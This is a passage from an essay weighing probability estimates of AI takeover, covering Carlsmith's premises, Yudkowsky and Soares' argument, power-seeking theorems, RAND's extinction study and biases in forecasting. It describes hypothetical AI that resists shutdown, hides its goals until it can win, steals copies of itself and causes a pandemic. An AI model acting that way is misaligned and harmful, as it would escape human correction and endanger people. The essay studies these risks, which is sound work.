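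He treated the 5% as a lower bound because power-seeking AI might cause a catastrophe without meeting all six premises, and he would have added a percentage point or two for this. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%, without saying in his note which premises had changed. Faster progress in AI can't explain all of the increase. Certainty about the first premise would have raised the product only to 7.9%, so he must also have become more pessimistic about a later premise or about scenarios outside the six.

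He wrote these numbers before ChatGPT existed, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Companies have since begun trying to build AI agents that pursue goals on their own, which supports the second premise. Someone who considers the first two premises settled and accepts his other four figures would get an overall probability of about 10%.

Carlsmith also tested how much his result depended on his inputs. Low estimates for each premise gave an overall probability of about 1%, and high estimates gave about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also tried a shorter version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This agreement only weakly supports his estimate, because he deliberately kept the two sets of figures consistent.

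### The spread among reviewers

Carlsmith later published reviews of his report, many of which gave an overall probability. Soares put it at 77% or more and Kokotajlo at 65%. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Christian Tarsney gave 12% and 3.5%, and the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel gave 0.4%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002%, almost four million times lower than Soares's figure.

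Multiplying the probabilities of the premises magnifies differences of opinion. A person who gives each of six premises 40% gets a combined probability of 0.4%, while 61% for each gives 5% and 96% for each gives 78%. Two people who disagree only moderately about each premise may therefore reach conclusions that differ by a factor of more than ten. But Thorstad and Soares also disagree about the premises themselves, since a reader would have to give each one about 8% on average to reach Thorstad's combined probability.

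In 2023 Carlsmith reported a similar exercise with 21 superforecasters, people chosen for their exceptional record on short-range forecasting questions. Their typical overall estimate was around 1%. Neither group was a random sample of informed people, so the average of their answers has no special authority. Dividing the argument into premises still helped, because each reviewer could show where they stopped accepting it.

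### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares don't multiply probabilities in their book, but a reader can set out their argument for extinction as four premises:

1. Developers who use present methods can't reliably train the goals they want into a superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence with other goals would seek power at humanity's expense.
3. It would win.
4. Humanity gets only one try, because nobody can correct the mistake afterwards.

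If the conclusion needs all four premises, a forecaster who is 95% sure of it must be almost 99% sure of each on average. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. This forecast is unconditional, so it also needs a fifth premise, that someone will build superintelligence in Roose's lifetime. Each of the five must then be about 99.9% probable on average.

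Kraus says the argument depends on three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. He doesn't claim that the argument is wrong.

### Can developers train the right goals?

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but AI companies make a language model by running an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model does well in training. Nobody can tell from those numbers how the model will behave in every new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but can't read its character from its DNA.

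They add that training a system to succeed also trains it to act as if it wanted things, just as a chess program acts as if it wanted to protect its queen. But many different wants can lead to the same behaviour in training. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, discusses an example from the book's online supplement while defending the book against a critical reviewer. An AI that has learned to paint a barn red might care about red barns, or about moving its arm smoothly, getting approving looks or seeing bright colours. Once the AI became much more capable, these goals would lead it to do very different things. The book's main precedent is human evolution, which favoured people who survived and reproduced but produced people who crave ice cream.

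The barn example shows that good behaviour in training doesn't reveal which goal a system has, but it doesn't show that the goal will be lethal. Kraus also points out that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, invent new tests and make changes, and no companies that needed to sell a useful product and obey the law. Harms replies that training on human approval can teach the wrong lesson. If slaveholders had trained an AI this way, he argues, it would have learned to defend slavery, and a system that can predict what people want to hear has an incentive to flatter them.

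The word "reliably" in the first premise also covers a wide range of failure rates. A method that works seven times out of ten is unreliable, so it satisfies the premise, but a 30% chance of failure would not make extinction nearly certain. The risk grows if many developers try. If ten companies each build a superintelligence and each has an independent 30% chance of failure, there is a 97% chance that at least one fails. But several of the others would probably succeed, and whether a misaligned system could defeat both people and the aligned systems falls under the third premise.

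Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism is that researchers could use AI systems to help align later ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve the problem by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell its good proposals from its bad ones. Kraus accepts that current chatbots are unreliable helpers but finds it hard to rule out systems that are clever enough to be useful and safe enough to use. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to rule out such systems almost completely to justify near certainty about the first premise.

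### Would a misaligned system seek power?

The second premise usually rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for almost any end. For example, Russell argues that a machine can't achieve its objective once someone has switched it off. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) make the strong claim that any open-ended goal will lead a sufficiently advanced AI to preserve itself and its goal, acquire resources, become more efficient and improve its technology. The two formal works they cite in support, by Turner and colleagues and by Tarsney, are more cautious.

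Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, studied simplified worlds in which an agent moves from one situation to another and collects rewards. Suppose an agent can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and later choose any of nine others. If rewards are assigned to the ten outcomes at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so an agent that pursues the best outcome will stay on in nine cases out of ten. With 99 outcomes available to an agent that stays on, the share rises to 99%. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, in worlds with the right structure, most ways of shuffling a set of rewards among the outcomes make it best to keep options open.

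But developers don't choose rewards at random. In the example, they could reward the machine most for being off whenever someone asks it to shut down. The theorem counts possible goals. To turn that count into a probability, a forecaster needs to know which goals training tends to produce. The theorem also applies to agents that always choose the best action, which trained systems do only roughly.

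In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) used decision theory to ask what a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and prefer choices that give it more choices later. He did not find a general tendency to acquire resources or improve itself, and concluded that the results at best weakly support a forecast of catastrophe. Thorstad (2024) argued in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that the leading theorems face five problems. To support the forecast, the theorems would have to show more than a preference for keeping options open. A chess program often prefers positions with many good moves, but it has no use for power over people.

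Tarsney (2025), in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*, found some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thought it might not help much in predicting what an agent will do. For example, whether a fortune or a seat in parliament would give an agent more power may depend on what the agent wants to achieve. We can predict more confidently that an agent will seek power when it has a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power, because that would serve almost any goal.

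Tarsney's last point makes the second premise depend on the third. An AI that could easily defeat humanity has a stronger reason to try than one that would probably lose. Carlsmith likewise notes that a system that understands strategy well is less likely to make attempts that will probably fail. The formal work therefore supports a substantial probability that an extremely powerful AI with an open-ended goal would seek power. It gives much less reason to expect this from a weaker system, or from one with a limited goal, such as booking a flight by Friday.

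### Would it win?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity fighting a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 fighting a modern army. They argue that the AI could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and invent weapons nobody anticipates. Three chapters of the book tell the story of Sable, a superhuman AI that steals a copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants.

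Kraus finds several points in the story where someone could have stopped Sable. Better security might have prevented the theft, biological laboratories could control access more strictly, and cheaper AI systems could have searched Sable's memory and messages for signs of a plot. By the time superintelligence exists, there may also be billions of other capable AI agents with reasons to resist a single ruler. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people won't know how to align those agents either, and that the agents might cooperate with each other and exclude humans. The third premise therefore depends heavily on the first.

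A story with many steps can illustrate a possibility, but its details don't make that possibility more likely. Blocking one step wouldn't make people safe, though, if Sable could do something else instead. Carlsmith lists the kinds of power an AI might use, including hacking, money, computing capacity, hired or deceived people, and automated factories, and describes limits on nearly all of them. For instance, new chips need factories that cost billions of dollars, and large laboratories are hard to hide. He also distinguishes being better than humans from being able to do anything physically possible. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that present systems can't cause humanity to lose control, and that they would have to become much better at long-term planning and evading oversight before they could.

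Researchers at RAND made a more systematic attempt to find out whether an AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or climate change to kill everyone. They did not consider whether an AI would try to.

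- **Nuclear weapons.** An AI that launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would probably not cause extinction. People live too far apart, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland.
- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. However, the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed almost everyone it reached. An AI would then still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
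- **Climate change.** Carbon dioxide alone would not make the whole planet uninhabitable. A few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could, and this is less than the weight of plastic that people produce in a year. The AI would have to make the gases without inspectors stopping it.

The team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it adopted that objective, controlled the necessary weapons or factories, persuaded people to help while hiding its actions, and kept operating after society had collapsed. It considered this very hard but not impossible, and accepted that someone might build such an AI without meaning to.

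This is better evidence against a flat denial than against a forecast of takeover, because the team could not rule out two of the three methods. The results do weaken the idea that human extinction would be easy, at least for an AI limited to known methods. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a superintelligence would not be limited to known methods, and that no study by humans can list the inventions of something much cleverer. But nobody can justify assigning a high probability to inventions they cannot describe.

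*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a response from the Existential Risk Observatory, makes a different objection, which is that conquerors seldom kill everybody, and an AI that had taken control could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. The essay gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam (roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population).

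The comparison leaves out that the bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion by a large army, which an AI would have to replace with robots or human followers. But the main objection is sound. RAND studied whether an AI could kill every human, and a takeover would require much less than that. To assess the third premise in any depth, forecasters would need another study, of how an AI might gain and keep control.

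### Is there only one try?

People made early aircraft safer by studying crashes. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't work for superintelligence, because the first serious failure would leave nobody to learn from it. They compare making superintelligence safe to launching a space probe, which engineers can't repair once it is far from Earth, and to running a nuclear reactor, where a reaction can grow faster than people can respond. They also compare it to computer security, where an intelligent enemy looks for every gap. Growiec and Prettner also think developers must solve alignment on the first critical attempt.

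Kraus's third question, about what happens before superintelligence, bears mostly on this premise. He expects job losses, scams or attacks involving AI to alarm the public and lead to regulation, whereas in the Sable story the world has no meaningful AI regulation and nobody suspects that an AI caused the plague. The authors answer that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Carlsmith offers some evidence against this, noting that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power and that societies have mostly refrained from cloning humans. He also gives reasons for doubt, including governments' slow response to climate change despite clear warnings.

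Developers could also learn from each generation of AI and use it to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system too weak to kill everyone is fundamentally different from one that can, so methods that worked on the first may fail on the second. Kraus objects that they don't explain why the two should differ so sharply. They would if ability jumped suddenly past some threshold, but a series of small improvements would give people more chances to notice trouble.

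Suppose developers test a system at five stages, and each test has a 60% chance of finding a dangerous flaw. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. But if the system behaves well until it is strong enough to win, all five tests will miss the flaw for the same reason, and the later ones add no protection. The fourth premise is therefore strong for systems that deliberately hide their goals or that change suddenly. For other systems, the argument supports the claim that a fatal first failure is possible, but not that it is close to certain.

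### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics of near-certain forecasts often assign a moderate probability to each step of the argument and multiply them to get a low overall probability. The reviewer whom Harms answers did this with five steps. He gave a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligence, 30% that ordinary training then fails to align it, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that no alarming near miss leads people to shut it down, and 80% that it is able to defeat humanity. The result is 2.6%, which the reviewer still considered a terrible risk, higher than his reader's chance of dying in a car crash.

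Yudkowsky calls this way of reaching a low number the multiple-stage fallacy, and Harms quotes his three complaints about it. He says people don't adjust the probabilities of later steps enough when they suppose that the earlier ones have happened. They also overlook other possible ways to reach the same outcome. Finally, they tend to give middling probabilities, so listing enough steps can make almost any event look unlikely.

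In August 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%, and reported about 2%. Trump won. One surprise doesn't refute a 2% forecast, but 50% was much too low for the later stages, because a candidate who had survived the first three would have shown unusual strength.

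The same thing can happen when the premises about AI share a cause. Imagine four premises that each have a 50% chance when considered alone. If they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 6%. Now suppose that controlling advanced AI is either very hard or fairly easy, with an even chance of each. If it is hard, each premise has a 90% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Every premise still has a 50% chance when considered alone, but the chance of all four is now:

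0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 33%

A forecaster who multiplies correctly gets the same answer. Once she supposes that the first premise is true, she should raise the probability of the second to 82%, the third to 89% and the fourth to 90%. If she leaves them all at 50%, her result will be about five times too low.

One premise can also make another less likely. If AI systems cause a trillion dollars of damage, governments may impose controls they would otherwise have rejected. Someone who expects a strong response might cut Carlsmith's fifth premise from 40% to 10%, which would reduce his total estimate from 5.1% to 1.3%. Correlation between premises therefore doesn't always make takeover more likely, and a critic of a low estimate has to explain which premises make each other more likely and why.

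Soares makes a related objection in *AGI Ruin Scenarios Are Likely (and Disjunctive)* (2022). He argues that any one of several routes could lead to disaster, while a good outcome requires many things to go right together. For example, researchers must solve the technical problem, and the organisations that build AI must be willing and able to use the solution. On this view, a forecaster should multiply the probabilities of the steps to survival, not of the steps to disaster.

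Anyone who treats ignorance as a 50% chance can reach opposite forecasts, depending on which outcome she breaks into premises. If she lists six things that must all happen for AI to take over and gives each 50%, takeover has a 1.6% chance. If she instead lists six things that must all happen for humanity to survive, the same method gives a 98.4% chance of disaster. Harms gives a milder example. Someone who thinks humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in any given year, and applies that figure to each of the next hundred years, ends up with a 63% chance of disaster.

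Carlsmith anticipated these problems in his report. He warned that people find it hard to fully imagine that an earlier premise is true, and that reluctance to give very high probabilities will push down the final probability in a long argument. But he also warned that a short argument can hide necessary steps. Some events do require many things to happen, and calling a calculation a fallacy doesn't provide a better estimate. Yudkowsky's complaints are good reasons to distrust a very low estimate that comes only from multiplication, but to justify near certainty, he still needs evidence that each step is almost sure to follow from the one before.

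### Gradual disempowerment and other omitted routes

A list of premises describes one route to AI takeover, and there may be others. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, collect a range of scenarios in which all or almost all humans die, and present them as possibilities that people can work to avoid. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish misaligned AI from deliberate misuse, failures within organisations, and competition that pushes companies to use unsafe systems. They argue that each step of each route needs its own evidence, and that combining all the routes into a single multiplication would be misleading.

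Gradual disempowerment is the route that differs most from Carlsmith's. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. This need gives ordinary people influence, even over leaders who care little about them. If AI systems do more of the work, generate more of the tax revenue and fight more of the wars, leaders will have less reason to consider what people want. These changes can also reinforce each other, since companies that no longer depend on workers may use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them.

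Growiec and Prettner explain why people may find each step hard to refuse. A company that keeps slow human managers will lose business to one that lets AI decide, and an army may face the same pressure. This process could happen without anyone suffering a trillion dollars of damage, and even while the economy grows quickly, so it could happen even if Carlsmith's fourth premise were false.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that depend on oil revenue, whose rulers rely less on taxes and are often less accountable to their citizens. The comparison supports their mechanism, but the result isn't automatic. Norway has earned vast sums from oil since the 1970s and remains a democracy, partly because it already had strong institutions when the revenue began.

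The weakest part of the argument is the claim that disempowerment would be permanent. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people who delegate decisions to AI may keep the right to overrule it, the ability to replace it and institutions that can change the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain control. Voters might notice the danger in time and use AI advisers to understand it. They might also find that they could no longer run hospitals, banks or power grids without the systems they wanted to restrain. Nobody has much evidence about which is more likely.

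Omitted routes can change a total considerably. The reviewer's 2.6% covered only misaligned AI, and he put the risk from misuse of AI at about 8%. Suppose a reader adds a 10% chance of gradual disempowerment, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one of them is:

1 − 0.974 × 0.92 × 0.90 ≈ 19%

The routes probably aren't independent. A treaty that stopped the development of advanced AI would block all three, and rivalry between states would make all three more likely. When risks tend to occur in the same futures, the chance of at least one is lower than this formula gives. At the extreme, if the two smaller risks occurred only in futures where the largest did, the total would be 10%.

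The 19% and the 2.6% are also estimates of different outcomes, because neither misuse nor a voluntary handover of power counts as an AI takeover. Adding gradual disempowerment does not directly support the claim that everyone dies.

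## How much confidence an argument can support

A forecaster can give every premise a careful probability, multiply correctly and still be wrong because she left out a premise or misunderstood one. If her calculation gives 99%, that is the probability of takeover assuming her argument is right. Her overall probability also has to account for the chance that her argument is wrong.

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) worked out how to do this for scientific reports on catastrophes. They focused mainly on tiny probabilities, such as the chance that a particle accelerator will destroy the Earth, but noted that the same reasoning lowers very high ones. They treat an argument as sound if its theory and model are good enough for the purpose and its calculations are correct. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, as Wegener's argument for continental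 drift did.

### Deriving the formula

Write X for the outcome and A for the argument being sound. If X happens, then either the argument was sound or it wasn't, so the probabilities of the two cases add up:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

Multiplying out each case, as for a chain of premises, gives:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument gives takeover a 99% chance, and the forecaster is 80% sure that the argument is sound. If it isn't, she would fall back on her other evidence and give takeover 10%. Her probability of takeover should then be:

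0.99 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.812

That is about 81%. To find how sure she must be of the argument to reach 95%, write a for P(A) and solve:

0.99 × a + 0.10 × (1 − a) = 0.95

a = 0.85 / 0.89 ≈ 0.955

A forecaster who is 95% confident of an AI takeover because of a long argument about a machine nobody has built would have to be about 95.5% sure that the argument contains no serious mistake. She could also reach 95% while only 80% sure of the argument, if she thought takeover had a 79% chance even without it, but she would then need other good reasons for the 79%.

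A forecaster shouldn't count the same doubt twice. Carlsmith's 5% already includes his doubts about each of his six premises, so P(A) should reflect only the doubts he left out, such as a missing premise or a badly defined term. Ord and colleagues point out that an argument can allow for errors in its parts but can never fully allow for the possibility that the whole argument is flawed. Correcting for that possibility matters much less for a moderate figure like Carlsmith's than for 99% or zero.

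### The same sum for "takeover is impossible"

Now suppose a sceptic has an argument that takeover is impossible. He is also 80% sure that his argument is sound, and would also give takeover 10% if it weren't:

0 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

He should give takeover a 2% chance. To lower that to one in a million while keeping the 10% chance of takeover if his argument is flawed, he would have to put the chance of a flaw at only 1 in 100,000. Huang's 0% would require an argument that cannot be wrong, or certainty that AI would be harmless even if the argument were wrong.

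| Chance that the argument is sound | Takeover 99% likely if sound, 10% if not | Takeover 99% likely if sound, 40% if not | Takeover impossible if sound, 10% likely if not | Takeover impossible if sound, 40% likely if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 75% | 4% | 16% |
| 80% | 81% | 87% | 2% | 8% |
| 95% | 95% | 96% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 99% | 98% | 98% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

If an argument has an 80% chance of being sound, and the risk would be 10% without it, the correction lowers the believer's forecast from 100% to 82% and raises the sceptic's from zero to 2%. The sceptic's change is smaller, but the difference between no risk and a 2% risk could decide whether a government pays for safety research. Ord and colleagues similarly note that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, while the same extra chance of a house fire does not.

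The paper's main example starts with a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

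Physicists have sometimes given even smaller numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. That figure may be right if current physics is correct, but nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

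### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on how often careful people make serious mistakes. A statistical study of medical journals estimated that 1 to 10 of every 1,000 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is higher. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know a patient could die. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

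They sort mistakes into three kinds:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. He didn't know about radioactivity, which physicists had not yet discovered, and the real figure is about 4.5 billion years.
- **Model.** In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium, though they understood the physics involved.
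- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The argument is sound only if it avoids all three. If the arithmetic is independent of the rest:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

Arguments for AI takeover involve little arithmetic, so most of the risk of error is in the theory and the model. For example, it may be a mistake to describe a future AI as an agent with one fixed goal. Longer arguments also have more places for an error. An influential 1999 study of an American collider used about 30 steps to show that the risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion per year. With only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%. If each step in a 30-step argument about AI had a 1% chance of error, the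 chance of at least one error would be 26%.

After that collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the study's reasoning. The study had relied on natural collisions in space not having destroyed the Earth or the stars we can see. But if they had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to notice, so our survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

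None of these error rates applies directly to AI. The medical papers and drug doses involved things people could check, but a false argument about superintelligence might go uncorrected for much longer. It would be hard to defend assuming a lower failure rate for arguments about AI than for those of physicists, but the exact figure is a matter of judgement.

### Can the formula prove too much?

When a forecast is 99%, doubt about the argument behind it nearly always lowers the probability, which can rise by only one point but could fall by up to 99. Doubt nearly always raises a forecast near zero, because it has much more room to rise than to fall.

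The formula allows some confident beliefs, because P(A) can be extremely high when people have tested an argument many times. As Ord and colleagues mention, lotteries depend on correctly calculating odds below one in a million. Nobody has been able to test an argument about superintelligence in this way.

The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose the forecaster in the first example thinks there is only a 50% chance that she should correct her 99% to 81%. Averaging the two figures gives 90%, so she should still lower her forecast even if she seriously doubts the method.

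The hardest number to choose is the probability of takeover if the argument fails. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that there is no good evidence for it, which is largely true. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to this kind of objection that people often have to get rough, disputed probabilities from experts' judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials to rely on either. These points support using a rough number to make a decision, but such a number can't justify a claim of 99%.

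### Adding independent arguments

A forecaster may answer that she doesn't rely on a single argument. If she has two, each with an 80% chance of being sound, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If either one is enough to make takeover 99% likely, she gets:

0.99 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.04 ≈ 95%

With a third such argument she would reach 98%. So several mediocre arguments can justify high confidence, provided that they really are independent.

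Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used this approach in a 2008 paper on whether black holes produced at the Large Hadron Collider could be dangerous. They argued that several different theories imply that such black holes would vanish almost at once. If that was wrong, the black holes would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, which would rule out the dangerous cases. If that was wrong too, black holes capable of consuming the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues considered the combination much stronger than any of its parts, but they still wanted more work before accepting the risk.

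Arguments that share an assumption give much less protection against error. Suppose both of the forecaster's arguments require superintelligence to have a single, far-reaching goal, and this assumption is 85% likely to be true. If it is true, each argument is 94% likely to be sound, so each is still about 80% likely to be sound overall. The chance that both fail is now about 15% instead of 4%, so her probability of takeover is only about 85%. Further arguments with the same assumption would hardly raise it.

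One way to test whether arguments are independent is to suppose that one is wrong and ask whether the others look weaker. The comparison with human evolution and the example of the AI that paints barns both support the claim that training produces unintended goals. If researchers found a reliable way to read and correct a system's goals, both would lose most of their force. The argument for gradual disempowerment would lose less, since companies could still replace workers with obedient machines, but it concerns a different outcome.

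The same test applies to sceptics' arguments. "Language models are a dead end" and "machines can't really understand anything" both assume that the weaknesses of present systems will last, so one new system could undermine both. "An AI would have no evolved desire to dominate" is much more independent of them, because it could be true even of a very capable machine. Each of these arguments counts only once, however many people repeat it.

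### Detailed stories and the conjunction fallacy

Forecasters can use the formula to account for their doubts about an argument, but people don't always notice when they should have doubts. One reason is that a detailed story can make an outcome seem more likely, even though adding details can never make the whole story more probable. Judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events is called the conjunction fallacy.

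Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked students to rank several statements about her by probability. The great majority ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When the students knew only that she was 31, almost all got the order right.

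Other experiments in the paper are closer to forecasting. In one, 245 Canadian students in 1982 estimated the chances of events in the following year. Half considered a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average estimate was 2.2%. The others considered an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood, and their average estimate was 3.1%.

Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a conference in Istanbul that year, 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, answered similar questions. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break at 0.47%. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people partly confuse the probability of both events with the probability that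 the invasion, if it happened, would lead to the break.

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted himself. The longer version may also have reminded people of a danger they would otherwise have overlooked. If so, the estimates for the shorter version were too low, and the story in the longer one helped correct them. A reader who had never thought of any way AI could take over may therefore have good reason to raise her estimate of takeover after reading about Sable, the fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares' book. But she should not give Sable's particular plan a higher probability than takeover by any means.

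Tversky and Kahneman also warn that a plan can seem too likely to succeed when it is told as a story. A series of likely steps leading to success makes a convincing story, but the plan could also fail in many ways, each too unlikely to be convincing by itself. This is a reason to doubt that Sable's plan would work, and equally a reason to doubt a reassuring story in which companies test each model, governments pass sensible laws and engineers switch off anything dangerous.

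One remedy is to count cases rather than estimate percentages. When the researchers asked students what percentage of surveyed men had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55, 65% gave the second group the higher figure, even though it is part of the first. When students were asked how many men in a sample of 100 fit each description, about 25% made that error. A forecaster could likewise imagine 100 possible futures, count those with a takeover, and then count how many of those resemble a particular story.

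### Hindsight and inevitability

Forecasters also draw on history, but past events can look more inevitable than they were. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each description had four possible outcomes. Some students learned no outcome, while others read that a particular one had happened, which was usually false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the description.

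English-speaking students who were told no outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. The average for a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% when that was the reported outcome. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Fischhoff called this "creeping determinism", but few students treated the outcome as inevitable. Only 2.1% of those who read an outcome gave it a probability of 100%.

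In another experiment, he told students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They still gave that outcome a probability about 9 points higher than students who hadn't been told it. Students who had been told an outcome and tried to guess how people without this knowledge would answer made a similar error.

FORRT's replication database page, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful attempt to repeat these experiments and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a combined effect of only 0.12. The two failures may come from the same project, because both studies also looked at symptoms of depression and their reports describe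 the main result in nearly identical words.

Studies using other methods have also found much evidence of hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs (2012) counted more than 800 papers on it, covering subjects such as medical diagnoses, labour disputes and terrorist attacks. The bias is probably real, but its size seems to vary with the people and the task.

It is less clear whether hindsight bias makes people overconfident about the future. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff suggests that someone who finds the past unsurprising may be surprised often later. That seems plausible, but Silverstein (2025), in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, knew of no earlier experiments showing that hindsight bias increases confidence in later judgements.

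A takeover forecaster might wrongly treat the Spanish conquest of Mexico as inevitable. A sceptic might make the same mistake about humanity's avoidance of nuclear war, and conclude that we will also manage AI. The absence of nuclear war in the 1960s rules out only an estimate of 100%. As Fischhoff remarked, nobody can prove wrong a person who says the chance was 7%, or 98.6%.

### Unpacking the alternatives

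*Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) studied this problem among professional observers of world politics. Experts who were committed to a general law of history and preferred definite explanations were more likely to deny that an outcome they had already explained could easily have been different. This correlation doesn't show that believing in such laws makes people rigid.

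In one experiment, experts judged how likely the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had been, at different points, to end peacefully or violently. Some of them first divided the violent endings into types, such as local or wider fighting, and conventional or nuclear war. These experts gave violence a higher probability than the others did, and they chose a later point at which peace had become inevitable.

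Unpacking an outcome in this way reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, but it can also lead them to overestimate those possibilities. Suppose an expert assigns a 70% probability to peace and 30% to violence. She then divides violence into four types and gives each 15%, which raises violence to 60% and her total to 130%. If she scales everything down so that the total is 100%, peace falls to 54%, but nothing in the exercise shows that 54% is closer to the truth than 70%.

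A forecaster who gives AI takeover a 95% probability could list the ways it might not happen. Progress might stall, governments might stop it, researchers might solve alignment, or the systems might have only limited goals. If each seems to deserve 5%, the alternatives total 20%, but her forecast left only 5% for all of them. She must either lower her forecast or explain why some alternatives deserve much less. A sceptic who gives takeover a low probability will have the same problem when listing the routes to it. As with the multiple-stage fallacy, a person can raise or lower a probability by choosing which side to divide into more pieces.

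### One-sided searches for arguments

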